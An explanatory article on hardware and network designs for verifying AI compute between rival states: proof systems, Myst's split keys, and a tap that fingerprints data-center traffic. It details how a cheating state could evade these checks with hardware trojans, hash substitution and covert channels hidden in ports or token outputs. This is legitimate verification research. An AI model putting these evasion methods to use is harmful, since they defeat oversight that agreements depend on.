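Newer proof systems can handle language models, though still slowly. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* cites one that took 803 seconds on an Nvidia A100 to prove one pass through a model with 13 billion parameters. A hundred such accelerators, out of a fleet of 200,000, could prove about 11,000 randomly chosen requests a day. If every proof passed, the verifier could be 95 percent confident that the prover had misreported less than 0.028 percent of the day's requests. The verifier could check the proofs on its own computers at home, but it would also need a reliable record of which requests the data center had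 handled.

### A key that no single chip holds

Mavroudis, Cvrcek and colleagues (2017), in *A Touch of Evil*, protect a private key by dividing it among chips from different suppliers. Their system, Myst, creates a key in four steps:

1. Each chip i picks a secret number xᵢ and computes Yᵢ = xᵢ · G, where G is a fixed point on an elliptic curve. Nobody can feasibly work back from Yᵢ to xᵢ.
2. Each chip sends the others a hash of its Yᵢ.
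3. When all the hashes have arrived, the chips reveal their Yᵢ and check them against the hashes.
4. They add the Yᵢ together to get the public key. The private key is the sum of the xᵢ, which no chip ever calculates.

The hashes stop a malicious chip from choosing its value after it has received the others. Without them, the chip could pick a value that makes the total equal a public key whose private key the attacker already knows.

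Each chip signs a message with its own share of the key, and the system combines the results. Several chips can also generate random numbers together. A doping trojan like the one that Becker and colleagues designed would make one chip's contribution predictable, but the combined number would stay unpredictable as long as at least one chip was sound.

If a key works only when all t chips in a group take part, it stays secret even if t − 1 of them are malicious. However, any one chip can stop the group from working. Requiring only k of the t chips makes the group more reliable, but fewer malicious chips are then enough to expose the key. The table shows this tradeoff for three chips.

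| Chips needed to use the key | Malicious chips that still can't learn the key | Chips that can refuse to work |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 3 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 of 3 | 1 | 1 |

Mavroudis and colleagues chose the first option and built a board with 120 smart-card chips. Decrypting a message took 119 milliseconds and signing one took 517, excluding about 169 milliseconds of preparation done in advance for signing. These times were the same whether a group had one chip or ten, because the chips work in parallel. Creating a key took about 90 milliseconds longer for each added chip. With its chips divided into 40 groups of three, the board performed 315 decryptions or 77 signatures a second. At that speed, one board could sign an attestation for each of the 8,000 accelerators in the earlier example in under two minutes.

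Dividing the key doesn't prevent false attestations. Mavroudis and colleagues note that someone who takes over a computer authorized to use the board can't extract the key but can have the board sign false documents. In a data center, the prover runs the computers around the board and could submit a false firmware measurement. Each chip would therefore need its own reliable way to receive the measurement.

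The benefit also depends on where the chips were made. Mavroudis and colleagues estimate the chance that a group of k chips is secure as

1 − q^k,

where q is the chance that any one foundry's chip is compromised. If q is 10 percent, three chips give 99.9 percent security. The formula assumes that the foundries fail independently. If one foundry made all three chips and compromised everything it made, the figure would be 90 percent, and adding more of its chips would not improve it.

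Mavroudis and colleagues name NXP, STMicroelectronics, Samsung and Infineon among the smart-card makers that own fabs. A particular chip may still have been made elsewhere, so a buyer would have to confirm which fab made each one. If all the chips share one designer, Myst protects only against changes made during manufacture. The chips also run software from a trusted developer, and a flaw in that software could defeat Myst without any trojan.

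A compromised supplier that provides one chip in every group could still shut down all 40 groups at once. A prover with influence over that supplier could stop the attestations but not forge them, so an agreement would have to treat missing attestations as seriously as false ones.

Two rival states could form a group from one chip made by each side. Neither could then forge a signature alone, and each would need to trust only its own chip.

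### One message through the tap

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, by Naci Cankaya and four colleagues, applies this one-sided trust to network monitoring. Its tap sits on the links between a data center and the outside world, unlike the taps on individual servers in the earlier example. It is meant to stop the results of a secret training run from leaving unnoticed, though it would not directly prevent the run itself.

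Suppose a customer sends a question to a language model in the data center. The reply goes through these steps:

1. Cleaning. A unit called an active warden overwrites parts of each packet in which the prover could hide a message. It also sends the packets on a fixed schedule, so that their timing carries no message either.
2. Hashing. A processor that the verifier relies on hashes the contents of a group of packets and sends out only the hash.
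3. Re-timing. A device that the prover relies on receives the hash and sends it on at a fixed time. This removes any signal that the verifier's processor might have hidden in the timing or the light.
4. Splitting. A passive optical splitter gives the prover a copy of what goes to the verifier. Another splitter lets the verifier's processor check that the prover's device passed on the hash unchanged.
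5. Recomputation. The prover hashes its own copy of the traffic. If the results match, only the agreed hash has left the building. Both sides store it and note when it arrived.
6. Challenge. Perhaps months later, the verifier picks a stored hash, and the prover has to produce the data behind it.

The cleaning step matters because even a port number can carry information. If an outside computer opens 1,000 connections a second and chooses between ports 5000 and 5001 each time, it can send about 10 megabytes a day. The warden replaces such numbers with random ones that both sides help to generate. Each side's device sends a hash of its random number before revealing the number itself, so neither side can steer the result when the tap combines the two sides' numbers.

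As an example of the challenge, suppose each hash covers 150 packets, and two replies take up 120 and 70 packets. The first hash covers all of the first reply and 30 packets of the second. The prover sends both questions and both replies to a guarded set of computers inside its own data center, which rerun the model, rebuild the 150 packets and hash them. A match with the first hash shows that the declared work accounts for the recorded traffic. The prover can't make up a different record later, because nobody can feasibly find other data with the same hash.

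Keeping the records is affordable. For 100,000 accelerators serving a language model, the prover would have to store at most about 1,260 petabytes a year. The hard drives would cost roughly €22.5 million, less than 1 percent of the cost of such a data center.

The groups of packets can't be too small, or the verifier could guess short replies by hashing likely phrases until one matched. Ten or more tokens (pieces of words) per hash should prevent this.

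The largest remaining leak is in the replies. Reruns of AI work don't always give exactly the same result, so the verifier has to tolerate small differences, and the prover could use them to hide about 0.1 bits in each token. With 200,000 accelerators each producing 2,000 tokens a second, that adds up to 40 megabits a second, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under three days. Making reruns exactly reproducible would close this leak.

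### Processors that only one side trusts

Cankaya wrote a companion working paper, *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit. He recommends that researchers give low priority to general-purpose processors and accelerators that two rival states could both trust. He therefore disagrees with those who want to verify such chips jointly.

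His two main reasons are the poor record of jointly trusted electronics in arms control and the possibility that an AI agreement would need verification within weeks or months. He also calls doping trojans nearly impossible to detect even with an electron microscope, but Sugawara and colleagues' images show that this is overstated for older processes.

Under his rule, a state never trusts a processor that it didn't make and assemble at home, even after inspecting it, so each state brings its own processors. The computers that answer challenges form at least three clusters, one trusted by the prover, one by the verifier and one by a third party. Splitters send every cluster the same data, and a result leaves the room only if the clusters agree.

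Few states can make their own accelerators, so each cluster can pair a small trusted chip with untrusted accelerators. The trusted chip gives an accelerator the declared inputs but not the declared result, then compares the accelerator's answer with that result itself, so a doctored accelerator can't just repeat what the prover claimed. But the prover supplies the inputs and might hide the expected answer in them, where a trojan could find it. Rerunning some of the work on another make of accelerator would again be a useful precaution.

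Both states still have to trust the optical parts. The simplest splitter is made of fused glass fibres, so an inspector with a microscope can confirm that it contains no electronics. Other parts let light through in only one direction. Either side could remove one of these parts without warning and examine it in a laboratory, which is far easier than inspecting a chip with more than a million logic cells. The transceivers at each end of a fibre are harder to check, because turning light into bits requires a sophisticated processor.

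The design also relies heavily on physical guarding. The verifier has to know who enters the data center and what equipment they touch, and it needs sensors to pick up suspicious radio or sound signals. Otherwise the prover could replace the tap or run a cable around it. Cankaya doesn't expect tamper-evident seals to be enough in the near future.

### What shows the verifier that its own tap is sound

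The prover recomputes each hash, which protects its secrets. If the verifier's tap sends anything except the correct hash, the prover notices and can complain. But if the prover's fab has altered the tap to send false hashes, the prover will see them too and not report them.

A later challenge might not expose the fraud. Suppose the tap contains a trojan that replaces the hash of some secret traffic with the hash of an innocent reply. When the verifier challenges that hash, the prover produces the innocent reply, the computers rerun it and everything matches. The trojan would need to receive the replacement hash, but the prover could hide that hash in the traffic.

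A programmable chip makes this harder, but *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* acknowledges that the chip's input and output circuits are in fixed places. Those circuits carry both the traffic and the outgoing hashes, so they would be an obvious target.

The verifier therefore needs its own evidence that the tap is sound. Under Cankaya's rule, it would make the tap's processors in its own country, which the United States and China could probably both do. It could also send known messages through the tap and check the hashes, but a tap with a trojan that activates only on a rare trigger would pass this test.

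Comparing the hashes from two taps on the same link is a stronger check. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* recommends building taps from several simple devices with different supply chains. To deceive the verifier, the prover would have to corrupt all of them and make them send the same false hash at the same moment. A single mismatch could expose the deception, although the prover could practise in secret on copies of the equipment.

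Two brands of tap may contain chips from the same foundry, which could put matching trojans in both so that they report the same false hashes. Comparing the taps' parts lists would help the verifier avoid this. A state with no suitable fab of its own could reasonably use chips from two foreign foundries instead, if the prover is unlikely to control both.

There is little experimental evidence for such cross-checks. Cankaya cites an earlier system, SAFER PATH, which uses a small trusted unit to manage many untrusted processors. Its security relies on the processors being physically different, but the prototype had 30 identical cores on one programmable chip. No published test appears to have compared taps from different fabs after someone doctored one.

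### When two chips disagree

If two taps give different hashes for the same traffic, at least one of the hashes is wrong. The hashes don't show whether the prover doctored one tap, the verifier doctored the other to create a false accusation, or a chip failed.

If two taps produce different hashes of the same traffic, the prover might offer data that matches one hash as proof that the tap that produced it is right. This proves little, because a prover that had tampered with that tap would have matching data ready. A third tap would usually identify the faulty one, but if two of the three came from the same compromised fab, the correct tap would appear to be the faulty one. A sealed recording of the original traffic, guarded by both sides, would be better evidence of which tap was wrong, but it wouldn't show who had tampered with the tap.

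Ordinary faults would make this worse. If 1,000 links each had two taps, and each pair disagreed by accident once in ten years (an invented rate), there would be about 100 accidental disagreements a year. A cheating state could hope to pass off a failed trojan as one of them. But if the verifier treated every fault as cheating, the agreement would soon collapse.

Cankaya wants both states to test the system beforehand to learn its normal faults, and to agree on how to investigate. They also need a limit on faults, because each deliberate fault in a device that sees secret data can leak one bit. He leaves open how a device could raise an alarm over a connection that a rival state can't block or fake.

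### What exists so far

Myst is the only one of the three systems that researchers have built and tested in full.

| Part | What exists |
|---|---|
| Fast chip with a checking chip | Complete design code and modelled costs |
| Key divided among chips | A working board with 120 chips |
| Splitters, hashing and shared random numbers | Established techniques |
| Active warden | A reprogrammed network switch that handles 100 gigabits a second |
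| Complete network tap | A design, and a simulation that handles about 39 megabits a second |
| Guarded computers for challenges | A design |
| Exact reruns of AI work | A proof of concept with a model of 4 billion parameters |

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* estimates that a demonstration tap would cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months. That seems plausible for a device that works when nobody is trying to defeat it. Showing that it withstands a hostile state would take longer, and Cankaya and his colleagues call for specialists to attack it.

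### Data centers without a tap

A commenter on the working paper objected that rival states would at least need a chip-tracking system that both trust. Without one, a government and its companies could put accelerators in a data center that the verifier doesn't know about. Cankaya agreed that this problem was very important, but he had left it out of scope and thought the solutions were more political than technical.

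The same objection applies to the other two designs, since all three check only equipment that the verifier knows about. Factory records and lists of chip numbers could help if the accelerators come from a foreign foundry. But a state with its own advanced fab wouldn't need a trojan, because it could make unlisted chips and use them in a secret data center.
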